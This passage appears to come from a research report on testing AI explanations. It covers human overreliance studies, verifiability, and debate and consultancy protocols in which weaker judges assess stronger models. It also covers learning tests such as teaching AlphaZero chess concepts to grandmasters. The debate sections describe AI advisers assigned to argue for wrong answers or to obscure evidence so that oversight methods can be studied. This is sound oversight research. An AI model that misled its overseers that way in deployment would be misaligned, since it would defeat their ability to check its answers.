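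The fraud study is better evidence about real work than a study of exam problems, but it used only three analysts, all the company had. They went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice could have affected the later results. The share of frauds they caught fell from 49.3% with the score alone to between 38.4% and 40.5% with the three explanation methods. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the standard error of such a difference is about 8 points, and the study can't rule out that explanations made analysts miss more fraud.

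In one dataset that Berger and colleagues analysed, more than 100 dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer, and those who received advice with explanations were no more accurate than those who received advice alone. Across 16 explanation conditions from four datasets, most with lay participants, Berger and colleagues found no clear overall improvement in how well people distinguished good advice from bad. These studies did not test whether practitioners benefit from the reasoning traces of current models, which may convey more than a list of features.

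Chen and Talwalkar recommend starting with tests that are easier to run, because practitioners have to take time away from their jobs to participate. One option is to train a program on the information that users would see, including the explanation, and measure how well it predicts the correct answer. If the explanation doesn't help the program, the explanation may contain little useful information. In the fraud case, the results of this test were consistent with those from the analysts, but the test does not imitate how people make decisions.

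For the model that advises home carers, a tester could use such a program to discard the weakest explanations. The tester could then compare the best two or three with answers alone, in a study with about 150 trainee carers per group. A final study with working carers would use real questions and the model's real error rate, and would let the carers call a pharmacist, as they could on the job.

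## Measuring how reliance changes as the task gets harder

The studies of exam problems and card fraud each used tasks of roughly one difficulty, so they can't show whether explanations become more useful as tasks get harder. Two experiments that compared easier and harder tasks seem to have opposite results. In one, explanations clearly reduced overreliance only when the task was hard. In the other, people with explanations did better than an automatic rule on photographs of everyday things but mostly did worse on the harder task, photographs of dogs.

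### Mazes with a drawn route

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked people which of four exits a maze led to. The easy mazes were grids of 10 × 10 squares, the medium ones 25 × 25 and the hard ones 50 × 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line carefully would find the mistake.

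Most people can solve even a large maze if they spend long enough on it, so the hard mazes were hard because they took effort, not because participants lacked knowledge.

The paper reports its effects as estimates from a statistical model but doesn't state the units. The units are almost certainly log-odds, because one interval runs up to about 154, and two percentages can't differ by that much. The last column of the table converts the estimates into odds ratios, which are the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in the first condition divided by the odds in the second.

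| Conditions compared | Estimate | 95% interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion alone and drawn route, easy mazes | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 | 1.2 |
| Suggestion alone and drawn route, medium mazes | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 | 2.5 |
| Suggestion alone and drawn route, hard mazes | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 | 5.7 |
| Written directions and drawn route, medium mazes | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 | 5.1 |
| Written directions and drawn route, hard mazes | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 | 5.1 |
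| Bonus of 1 cent and bonus of 50 cents, hard mazes | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 | 2.5 |

On hard mazes, someone who would accept half of the wrong suggestions without a route would accept about 15% of them with one. On easy mazes, the route made no clear difference, possibly because people almost never overrelied on the suggestions even without it. Without a route, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 53 times as high on medium mazes as on easy ones. At that ratio, if people accepted 30% of wrong suggestions on medium mazes, they would accept fewer than 1% on easy ones.

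The result on medium mazes is too uncertain to establish that there was no effect. Its interval includes effects as large as the one on hard mazes, and the paper does not test whether the two effects differ. The evidence supports a benefit on hard mazes but does not show at what maze size it begins.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the results by proposing that participants tend to weigh the effort of each option against its benefit. They can accept the suggestion, check it or solve the maze themselves. Suppose that a hard maze takes two minutes to solve and a drawn route takes 15 seconds to check. Without the route, participants can only be sure of the answer by solving the maze, and many will accept the suggestion instead. The route lets them be sure in 15 seconds. An easy maze might take only five seconds to solve, so a drawn route can hardly save any time.

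The written directions are the best evidence for this account. They gave the same route as a list of steps ("left, up, right, up"), which the reader had to trace through the maze. They contained the same information as the drawn line but took more work to use. The researchers found no difference at any difficulty between written directions and no explanation. In another condition, the part of the route after an illegal move through a wall appeared in blue. None of the 15 people in this condition accepted a wrong suggestion, though each saw only about three.

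Another experiment tested the benefit side by raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents, which reduced overreliance. In a separate experiment on preferences, participants repeatedly chose between doing a maze with only the suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits. On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 credits more for a drawn route than for written directions. That difference was worth about two cents, so it shows which explanation they preferred rather than a strong wish to have one.

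The account also implies that people will check less as models improve, because a check only helps when the AI is wrong. If each check takes 15 seconds, finding one mistake takes five checks (75 seconds) on average at 80% accuracy and 20 checks (five minutes) at 95%. A tester who lowers the model's accuracy to collect more errors may therefore see more checking than users of the finished product would do.

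### Shared participants and abandoned studies

The stated sizes of the five studies add up to 1,156, but the paper gives a total of 731 participants. The second study compared 170 new people, who saw written directions, with the 170 people from the first study who had seen drawn routes. The third study recruited 31 new people and reused 255 from the first two. Counting each person once gives 340 + 170 + 31 + 114 + 76 = 731.

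The first three studies therefore depend on the same people with drawn routes. If that group was unusually careful, drawn routes would look better in all three. The fourth study is an independent replication because it recruited 114 new people. It again found less overreliance with drawn routes on hard mazes (odds ratio of about 12).

Before the maze studies, the researchers had registered plans for two experiments in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text. The easy version had one paragraph and the hard version had five, and the explanation highlighted the answer in the text. They stopped both experiments early because there did not appear to be a large effect, and they do not report the results. They suspect that five paragraphs are still easy to skim, and several participants said they had skimmed or searched the text. This suspicion would fit the view that reliance depends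 on effort, but the researchers formed it after seeing the data. They then chose mazes partly because mazes let them control difficulty and make explanations easy to check, so the size of the effect on mazes is a poor guide to its size on other tasks.

### Everyday objects and dog breeds

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay participants photographs with a real image classifier's label and confidence score, and asked them to decide whether each label was right. Half of the participants saw photographs from ImageNet, a collection that covers 1,000 kinds of animals and objects, and half saw photographs of 120 dog breeds. Before each question, everyone read a short definition of the label and saw three example photographs.

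Three groups also saw a heat map. One group's map came from GradCAM, and another's came from Extremal Perturbation (EP), which searches for the areas that give the classifier most confidence in its label. The third group's map marked the most noticeable object, without using the classifier. A fourth group saw the classifier's nearest neighbours, the three training photographs with the same label that it treated as most similar to the new one.

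The paper reports that people with heat maps were correct up to 88.77% of the time on ImageNet, compared with 80.79% for the AI alone. On dogs, people scored 76.45% and the AI alone scored 81.14%. The AI alone accepted a label whenever its confidence score exceeded a threshold, 0.55 for ImageNet and 0.50 for dogs. The figures for people are estimates for the natural mix of photographs, in which most labels are correct.

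These comparisons are not quite fair, because the rule's scores cover every photograph, while the estimates for people leave out about a fifth, which had certain middling confidence scores. Based on information in the appendix, the rule's accuracy on the photographs that the estimates cover is about 85% on both collections. On these ImageNet photographs, people who saw only the label and the confidence score did no better than the rule, at 84.79%, and the best heat maps added four percentage points.

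On dog images, every group did worse than the rule. The 76.45% appears to be the score of people who saw no explanation. GradCAM maps raised the score to about 80%, by the same kind of calculation, and nearest neighbours raised it to 82.88%. Accepting every label would have given a score of about 82%.

The next table separates right labels from wrong ones for the unaltered photographs that participants judged. Half of these photographs had wrong labels. The percentages come from the paper, and the sensitivity scores (*d′*) were calculated from them for this report.

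| What participants saw besides the label and score | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels accepted | ImageNet: *d′* | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels accepted | Dogs: *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 39.2% | 1.34 | 75.1% | 58.3% | 0.47 |
| GradCAM map | 89.1% | 40.6% | 1.47 | 77.9% | 60.5% | 0.50 |
| EP map | 86.7% | 39.7% | 1.37 | 79.0% | 67.5% | 0.35 |
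| Map of the most noticeable object | 83.8% | 39.6% | 1.25 | 71.2% | 53.8% | 0.46 |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.3% | 36.7% | 1.58 | 79.6% | 67.0% | 0.39 |

On ImageNet, nearest neighbours helped people accept more correct labels and fewer wrong ones. On the dog images, nearest neighbours and EP maps increased overreliance by about nine percentage points, and no explanation clearly made people better at telling correct labels from wrong ones.

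Nearest neighbours both lowered and raised accuracy on dogs in the paper, depending on how many of the classifier's labels were right. When the researchers added photographs altered to fool the classifier, only a third of the labels that participants judged were right. People who accepted more labels therefore made more mistakes, and accuracy fell from 61.71% without an explanation to 57.20% with nearest neighbours. Without the altered photographs, most of the labels were right, so accepting more of them raised accuracy.

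The study also graded photographs as easy, medium or hard, but these grades are a poor measure of how hard a photograph is for people. A photograph counted as hard if the classifier was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Participants could see the confidence score, so the hard photographs were the ones with misleading scores. The comparison between ImageNet and dogs is a better guide to difficulty for the user.

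### Does checking cost reconcile the two results?

The results of the two experiments are consistent if explanations help when they make an answer easier to check than to work out. A drawn route does this for a large maze, but a heat map over a dog's head doesn't, because it shows which area mattered but not which feature in that area, as with the foxes in Colin and colleagues' study. The map would probably look much the same if the label were wrong.

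For the check to be useful, wrong answers must also fail it more often than right ones. In the maze study, every wrong route crossed a wall. Nearest neighbours provided a similar check for some ImageNet photographs. When the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, the neighbours showed the lorikeet's blue and orange pattern, which the bird in the photograph lacked. For dogs, the neighbours often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the right one, so the comparison seemed to confirm a wrong label.

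Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people did badly on dogs because they didn't know the breeds, but some of the evidence fits this less well. Before each question, the researchers asked participants whether they knew the category. Without an explanation, people were right 61.9% of the time on breeds they said they knew and 61.6% on the others. With nearest neighbours, they did slightly worse on the breeds they said they knew. These results don't directly support the suggestion, though they may only mean that people can recognise a breed's name without being able to tell the breed from similar ones.

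Neither experiment measured how long a check took or how often people did it correctly. The experiments also differed in much besides the effort of checking. One used a simulated AI with four possible answers, and the other used a real classifier with yes-or-no decisions. The reconciliation of their results is a good hypothesis, but it still needs its own test.

A tester could run that test within one task, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs. One group would see a heat map, and another would see two labelled pictures showing the feature that separates the suggested breed from the most similar one. A separate group would check answers with each kind of explanation while the tester recorded their time and accuracy. If the account is right, the labelled pictures should make checking quicker and more accurate and also reduce overreliance in the main study. If overreliance fell just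 as much with explanations that did not improve checking, the account would be wrong.

### What an easy task can predict

Drawn routes greatly reduced overreliance on the largest mazes but showed no benefit on the smallest, so a tester who had tried only the smallest might have abandoned them. An explanation that doesn't improve decisions on an easy task may therefore still improve them on a hard one. Success doesn't reliably carry over between tasks either, since nearest neighbours made people better at judging ImageNet labels but not dog breeds.

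Easy tasks are still useful for finding bad explanation methods, because they can show whether an explanation conveys any information. But measuring how an explanation affects reliance requires a task on which people would accept some wrong answers without the explanation.

The hard task used in the test also has to be hard for the same reason as the task the explanations are intended for. An explanation method that saves people effort on mazes may still fail on X-rays, which most people lack the medical knowledge to read.

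### Earlier studies and the argument from verifiability

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people work with an AI that was about as accurate as they were, so they could not do better just by agreeing with it more often. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that explanations in that study were no better than showing the AI's answer alone, and that they made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Even explanations written by people had this effect.

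Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations would save little work on either kind of task in Bansal and colleagues' study, for different reasons. One task was to judge the sentiment of reviews, which people can do almost as quickly as they can read an explanation. The other was to answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, where following the explanation's written argument may take as much effort as answering the question. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not measure how much effort checking took on those tasks.

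Fok and Weld (2024) argue more generally that AI assistance improves decisions only when it makes the AI's recommendation easier to verify. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) takes up this argument and distinguishes verifiability from faithfulness. A user may be able to confirm an answer without learning how the model reached it. For instance, a model could find a conference schedule by a method nobody understands, and the organiser could still check that no speaker appears in two rooms at once.

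An explanation from the model that advises home carers could give the amount of paracetamol in each product and the daily limit. The carer can compare those figures with the packets and add up the amounts. An explanation such as "These medicines are generally well tolerated together" may be equally true, but it contains no figures for the carer to check.

Zhang and colleagues also analyse how many checks a person needs. Suppose a schedule has 20 requirements and a faulty one breaks only one. Checking one requirement at random finds the fault only 5% of the time, so the organiser must check nearly all of them to be confident. Some problems allow much better checks. To test whether a large table of numbers is the product of two others, a person can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by the same random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong table has at least a 50%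 chance of failing each test, so its chance of passing five is at most 1 in 32.

More checks also give people more chances to make mistakes. Someone who gets each check right 95% of the time will complete five without a mistake only 77% of the time. The paper's theorems assume these error rates, and its experiments used only language models, so it doesn't show how reliably people do the checks. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier experiments that gave each judge one step of an argument produced unreliable combined verdicts.

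### Experts and time pressure

Expertise should make checking easier, because a specialist knows what a wrong answer would look like. It also makes the problem itself easier to solve, so it doesn't necessarily make explanations more useful. The dermatologists in Berger and colleagues' data, for example, did no better with explanations than with advice alone.

People who have the knowledge to check may also lack the time. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians said they had no time to study explanations for individual patients. The clinicians asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed a clinical validation, which they would need to read only once. A test that gives doctors unlimited time could therefore find a benefit that would disappear in a busy clinic.

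Nguyen and colleagues tested 11 machine-learning experts. Those shown nearest neighbours were right 76.67% of the time, and those shown GradCAM heat maps 68.00%. The groups had six and five people, so the difference may be due to chance. Knowing how a heat map works doesn't help anyone recognise an unfamiliar bird. A medical study should instead compare people with different levels of medical knowledge, such as students, general practitioners and specialists.

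Designers can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. In another 2021 study, Buçinca and colleagues used cognitive forcing, which includes making people wait before they see the AI's explanation. This reduced overreliance but also made people reject more of the AI's right answers, according to Vasconcelos and colleagues, so making people hesitate does not by itself help them find the mistakes.

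### Arguments for opposing answers

Another way to expose mistakes is to show the user arguments for more than one answer, as Palod and colleagues did with their two-sided explanations. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with stories of about 5,000 words. Freelance writers read each story and argued for either the right answer to a question or a tempting wrong one, using up to three quotations as evidence. They earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer.

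The 194 judges had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations for both answers, and others saw the arguments as well. Clicking on a quotation took the judge to its place in the story. Judges were most accurate with the story and quotations, and least accurate with the story alone. Adding the arguments did not help, and judges who said they had read them did no better than those who had ignored them.

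One question was about what showed that a space pilot was humble. The right answer was that he didn't realise people at a bar would treat him as a celebrity. The argument for the wrong answer was based on his reaction to being given a gold watch, and it included real quotations about his indifference to prestige. A judge could easily confirm that the quotations were genuine and still be misled, because they supported a reasonable reading of the wrong scene.

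The time limit may also have mattered, although changing it to 60 or 120 seconds made almost no difference in a pilot. The two writers also never responded to each other, which may have been another fault. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, but judges still performed about the same with arguments as without them.

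Later experiments found that debate could help. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) hid the story from the judges, who had to rely on what the debaters told them. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. In the study by Michael and colleagues, many mistakes under consultancy happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

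*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from finding evidence. This agrees with the earlier result that quotations helped and arguments didn't. A study that hides the source material is therefore weak evidence about users who have the material but can't evaluate it.

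### Choosing a fair comparison for debate

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that consultancy is also a weak baseline. Researchers usually make the single adviser defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the adviser would then be right 50% of the time, so debate can outperform consultancy just because a debate judge always hears a case for the right answer.

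They propose measuring how much more an AI gains by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. If the judge gives the AI's answer a probability of 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6) = 0.29. The score is zero if the judge believes everything the AI argues. In a small demonstration with 100 school maths questions and a language model as judge, debate scored highest, while consultancy scored lower than giving the judge no help.

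In a fairer comparison, the judge gets an argument for each side, but the two sides don't respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes this comparison, which it calls double consultancy, and breaks down the results by difficulty.

| What the judge saw | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
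| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Debate improved accuracy by 9.0 percentage points over a single adviser on both easy and hard questions. It improved accuracy over two separate advisers by 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from hearing both sides, and any benefit from the exchange itself appeared mainly on hard questions. The judge was a language model, so people may not benefit in the same way.

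### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues studied judges that could see the whole problem but were worse at solving it than the model they were judging. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the baseline, the proposer defended its solution and there was no critic.

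The critic helped the judges in three of five model pairings. With the main instructions, the judges' average F1 score across right and wrong solutions rose by 14.0 to 15.7 points in those pairings. They accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairings.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. When the solution was a program, the critic could name an input that produced the wrong output, and the judge could work through that one case. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Judges in those pairings checked less with a critic than without one.

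The two conditions either both held or both failed in all five pairings, so the study can't show whether one alone would be enough. The successful pairings also had the most capable models. The result still fits the human maze results, where a drawn route helped people because it led them to a fault they could confirm.

Extra rounds of argument made little difference in any of these studies. Elasky and colleagues got most of the benefit from a single critique, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found that judges were as accurate after one turn as after two. A tester with a limited budget can therefore start with one critique per answer.

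Before running a large study of the medicine adviser, the tester could have the critic and a group of carers each classify the same answers as right or wrong. If the critic does no better than the carers, its objections are unlikely to help them. In a small pilot, the tester could then record how often carers check the packet or leaflet after reading an objection and before deciding. The tester could also include some mistaken objections to see whether carers reject them.

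## Testing whether people can learn from a model that outperforms them

The reliance studies measured decisions that people made while they could see the AI's answer. A tester can also measure how well people decide without the AI after studying its explanations. If carers then judge new pairs of medicines better than before, they have learned something about medicines, since they had no AI answers to copy. This test suits discovery tasks, where the model may have found patterns that its users don't know.

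### The design of a learning test

A learning test needs a baseline test, a period of teaching, a second test on new cases and a control group.

The baseline test measures what participants already know, so that the tester does not credit the explanations for that knowledge. The second test uses new cases because someone can memorise that warfarin and aspirin are dangerous together without knowing why. The tester should write all the questions first and then divide them randomly between the two tests. Otherwise, scores might rise because the second test was easier.

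The control group takes both tests and studies the same cases with the correct answers but without explanations, because people often improve just by practising and seeing correct answers. Suppose that carers who study explanations go from 54% to 70%, while the control group goes from 54% to 64% (these numbers are invented). The uplift from the explanations is (70 − 54) − (64 − 54) = 6 percentage points. Without the control group, the tester would have credited the explanations with all 16 points. A further test some weeks later would show how much the carers remember.

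A good score does not show that the explanations were faithful, because a textbook chapter on drug interactions could also raise the carers' scores without describing the model.

### Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in the program that human players lack and teach them to grandmasters.

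AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network represents each position as a long list of numbers, with 16,384 numbers in one of the two layers where the researchers looked for concepts. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines from the same search. They then looked for a list of weights that made the weighted sum of these numbers at least as high at each step of the preferred line as at the same step of the worse lines. Such a list of weights amounts to a direction in the network.

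In a toy network with three numbers per position, the preferred line might lead to (2, 5, 1) and a worse line to (3, 2, 1). The weights (0, 1, 0) give these positions scores of 5 and 2, so this direction could represent whatever the preferred line achieves. Many other sets of weights would also separate the two lines, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to set most weights to zero. When a plan worked by preventing something, they reversed the comparison.

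A direction found this way has no name, and it may represent something trivial or familiar. The researchers used three filters:

1. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that the program had learned late in its training.

2. They kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI. For each concept, they collected other positions where the same direction separated the preferred line from a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. It trained on some of the positions and took a test on the rest. Students improved much more this way than by training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

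3. They removed concepts that human games could account for. They ran thousands of positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. A concept passed if the patterns in AlphaZero's games reconstructed its direction more accurately than the patterns in human games did. This removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 175 of every 10,000 candidates would survive both of the last two filters.

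Passing the last filter is evidence that a concept is rare in human play, but it doesn't show that no human has thought of it. The researchers acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective, since almost any complex chess idea resembles a known one.

### Teaching the concepts to four grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, names the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but does not link the names to the scores.

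Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they chose a move in each position. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random. They gave the players no names or descriptions for the concepts, so the continuations were the only explanation. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero had chosen it.

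| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching | Reported change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +6 |

The 15 in the last row is probably a misprint for 16. Seven out of 15 would be an improvement of 9 points, but the reported improvement is 6. The preprint gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which is 7 out of 16 and matches the reported improvement.

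All four players improved. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, this would happen by chance one time in 16. But the first player started from zero, so could not get worse, and contributed five of the 11 extra correct answers. The other three together went from 13 to 19 correct answers out of 40.

Schut and colleagues also compared the 13 concepts. Scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. They call this gain statistically significant and give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Gains and losses come in whole puzzles, so with eight rises, three ties and two falls averaging 0.85, the standard error can't be much below 0.3. The gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors rather than seven. That is still some evidence of improvement, but the calculation assumes the concepts are independent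 even though each player studied several. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

### What the grandmasters may have learned

The experiment with people had no control group, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general. They think that players of this strength are less prone to this because they routinely look for such moves. That is plausible, but a first-phase score of 13 out of 52 left plenty of room for a general hint to help. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, a comparison that the experiment with the AI students included.

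The scores may also understate what the players learned. According to the preprint, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their third-phase comments but then played a different move, which counted as wrong.

The players' comments show that they followed many of the solutions. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where Black would want to chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the move "clever as it provokes h6". But players already know this trick. Schut and colleagues considered a different part potentially new, a queen sacrifice that the weakness made possible in one continuation, and the comment they quote does not mention it. On new puzzles for this concept,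 the grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

Another case shows why a tester should not rely on comments alone. One concept involved giving up a pawn to gain space on the board. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first phase, studied the continuation, described the plan accurately and said that it "seems convincing to me". In the third phase, the same player did not apply the idea in a new position, rejecting AlphaZero's move because Black could reply with a rook move that kept the extra pawn. In AlphaZero's evaluation, the rook would be badly placed there.

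It is also unclear what the puzzles for a concept have in common. Schut and colleagues wrote the descriptions of the concepts themselves and say they may not capture the concepts fully. To check whether players had learned a particular concept, a tester could mix new positions from two concepts and ask the players to sort them. Someone who had only learned to expect surprising moves could not do this.

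### Sex differences in retinal photographs

Chess players bring years of relevant experience to the puzzles, but on some other tasks people start with almost no useful intuition. Ophthalmologists look at photographs of the retina every day but normally cannot tell from them whether the patient is a man or a woman, although neural networks can. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out how men's and women's retinas differ and teach people the difference.

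They trained a network to classify the photographs by sex. Its heat maps mainly highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They also used the network to alter photographs so that it would classify them more strongly as male or female. The male versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes.

Neither method identified a feature that a doctor could look for, so the researchers wrote down 14 specific guesses, for example that men's vessels have more branches. Nine of the guesses held up when tested on 100 new photographs, and five of those nine held up on another 400. In men, the vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

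The second round of testing was worthwhile. The difference in the number of branches was about 1.07 standard deviations on the first 100 photographs but only 0.27 on the next 400. A tester who taught people everything that passed the first round would have included four features that the second did not confirm.

Next, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs took a test of 100 pairs, choosing the man's eye in each. They then had about 15 minutes of training, which consisted of a presentation on the features and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Finally, they took another test of 100 pairs without feedback.

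| Group | Before training | During practice with feedback | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Novices | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups started close to the 50% expected from guessing and improved by about 14 percentage points. This improvement among 57 participants is much firmer evidence of learning than the chess study provides. Practice scores were higher than final scores, so reporting only the practice scores would have overstated what people could do without feedback.

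The participants' final scores are also close to the network's, which had an AUROC of 0.658 on one set of photographs and 0.728 on another. The scores are comparable because an AUROC also measures choices between random pairs. But this was a weak network, trained on 3,306 images. Delavari and colleagues cite an earlier network, trained on almost 1.8 million, that reached 0.97. The participants had therefore learned only a small part of what a retinal photograph can show about a person's sex.

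Every participant received the same training, so the study can't separate the effect of being told about the features from the effect of practice. People might have improved just by seeing 50 pairs with the right answers marked, even if nobody had told them about blood vessels. A control group that did only the practice would separate the two effects.

The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a study of telling the sex of day-old chicks. Professionals took years to become good at it, but novices matched them once someone pointed out the distinguishing feature. The hard part of such tasks may be finding the feature rather than learning to use it. If so, a tester can recruit novices for a first study and specialists for later ones.

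The study was about learning, not faithfulness. The researchers confirmed the five differences by measuring photographs but did not test whether the network relied on them. They could test this by lightening the area around the optic disc in men's photographs and checking whether the network's answers changed.

### Spotting fake hotel reviews

In Lai, Liu and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, people who had taken a tutorial beat random guessing by only about a quarter as much as the models did.

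One possible reason is that the evidence in a review consists of many weak clues. The word "Chicago" makes a review slightly more likely to be fake, but plenty of genuine guests also name the city. A program can give each word an exact weight and add up the weights, while a reader who has learned the same words has to balance them by feel. A tester could check this explanation by giving one group a scoring sheet with points to add or subtract for each clue. If that group did much better, the problem would be combining the clues rather than knowing them.

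### When a correct explanation makes people worse

A learning test can also show that explanations do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues taught people a game with the same structure as noughts and crosses but a different layout, so that they would not recognise it. In each position, participants chose between two moves. Some learned from examples with explanations in words and pictures. Others learned without explanations, which gave the study the control group that the chess and retina studies lacked.

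The explanations came from a program that learns a strategy as a set of explicit rules. In the rules below for the player using X in noughts and crosses, a "pair" is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty.

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, make a move that gives X two pairs and leaves O with none. O can block only one of them.
- To win in three moves, make a move that gives X exactly one pair. After O blocks it, X must be able to win in two moves.

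Counting pairs saves a lot of work. Suppose X has just made a third mark and O has two, so four squares are empty. A player who didn't think in pairs would have to consider O's four possible replies and X's three possible moves after each, or up to 12 continuations, to see that X will win. One turn earlier, with six squares empty, looking ahead to the end of a three-move win could mean considering 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 360 continuations.

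Ai and colleagues proposed that people can benefit from a learned rule only if it falls within a "cognitive window", which limits both how complex the rule is to state and how much a person has to keep in mind while following it. In their experiments, people who received explanations within the window did significantly better on new positions than people who learned on their own, while those who received explanations outside it did significantly worse.

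The explanations stated the program's own rules, and those rules led to winning moves, so unfaithful or wrong explanations cannot account for the harm. The researchers attribute the harm to rules that required too large a search and offered no shortcuts. Participants may have replaced a rough method that worked fairly well with an exact one they could not finish. The experiments used simple games, so the limits may differ for people who can write things down or practise for longer.

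Before a large study, a tester can check for this problem by asking a few people to think aloud while they apply an explanation to one case. Most of the carers could follow the rule "add up the paracetamol in both products and compare it with the daily limit". They would probably lose their place if a rule required them to trace how six medicines affect one another's breakdown in the liver, even if that rule is just as accurate. The tester could replace it with a lookup table and test whether carers do better.

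### Understanding AI-written proofs

Checking an answer and learning from it are more separate in mathematics than in medicine or chess. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If it accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to follow the argument. A mathematician could therefore justifiably trust an AI-written proof without being able to say why the theorem is true.

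The four-colour theorem, an example from before modern AI, states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked well over a thousand cases, and Georges Gonthier later verified a proof with a proof assistant. There is no serious doubt about the result, but reading through the cases gives little sense of why the number is four.

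A model may try many approaches and then write up the one that worked, as mathematicians also do. The resulting proof can be readable, valid and instructive while revealing little about how the model found it. Readability, correctness and faithfulness therefore need separate tests.

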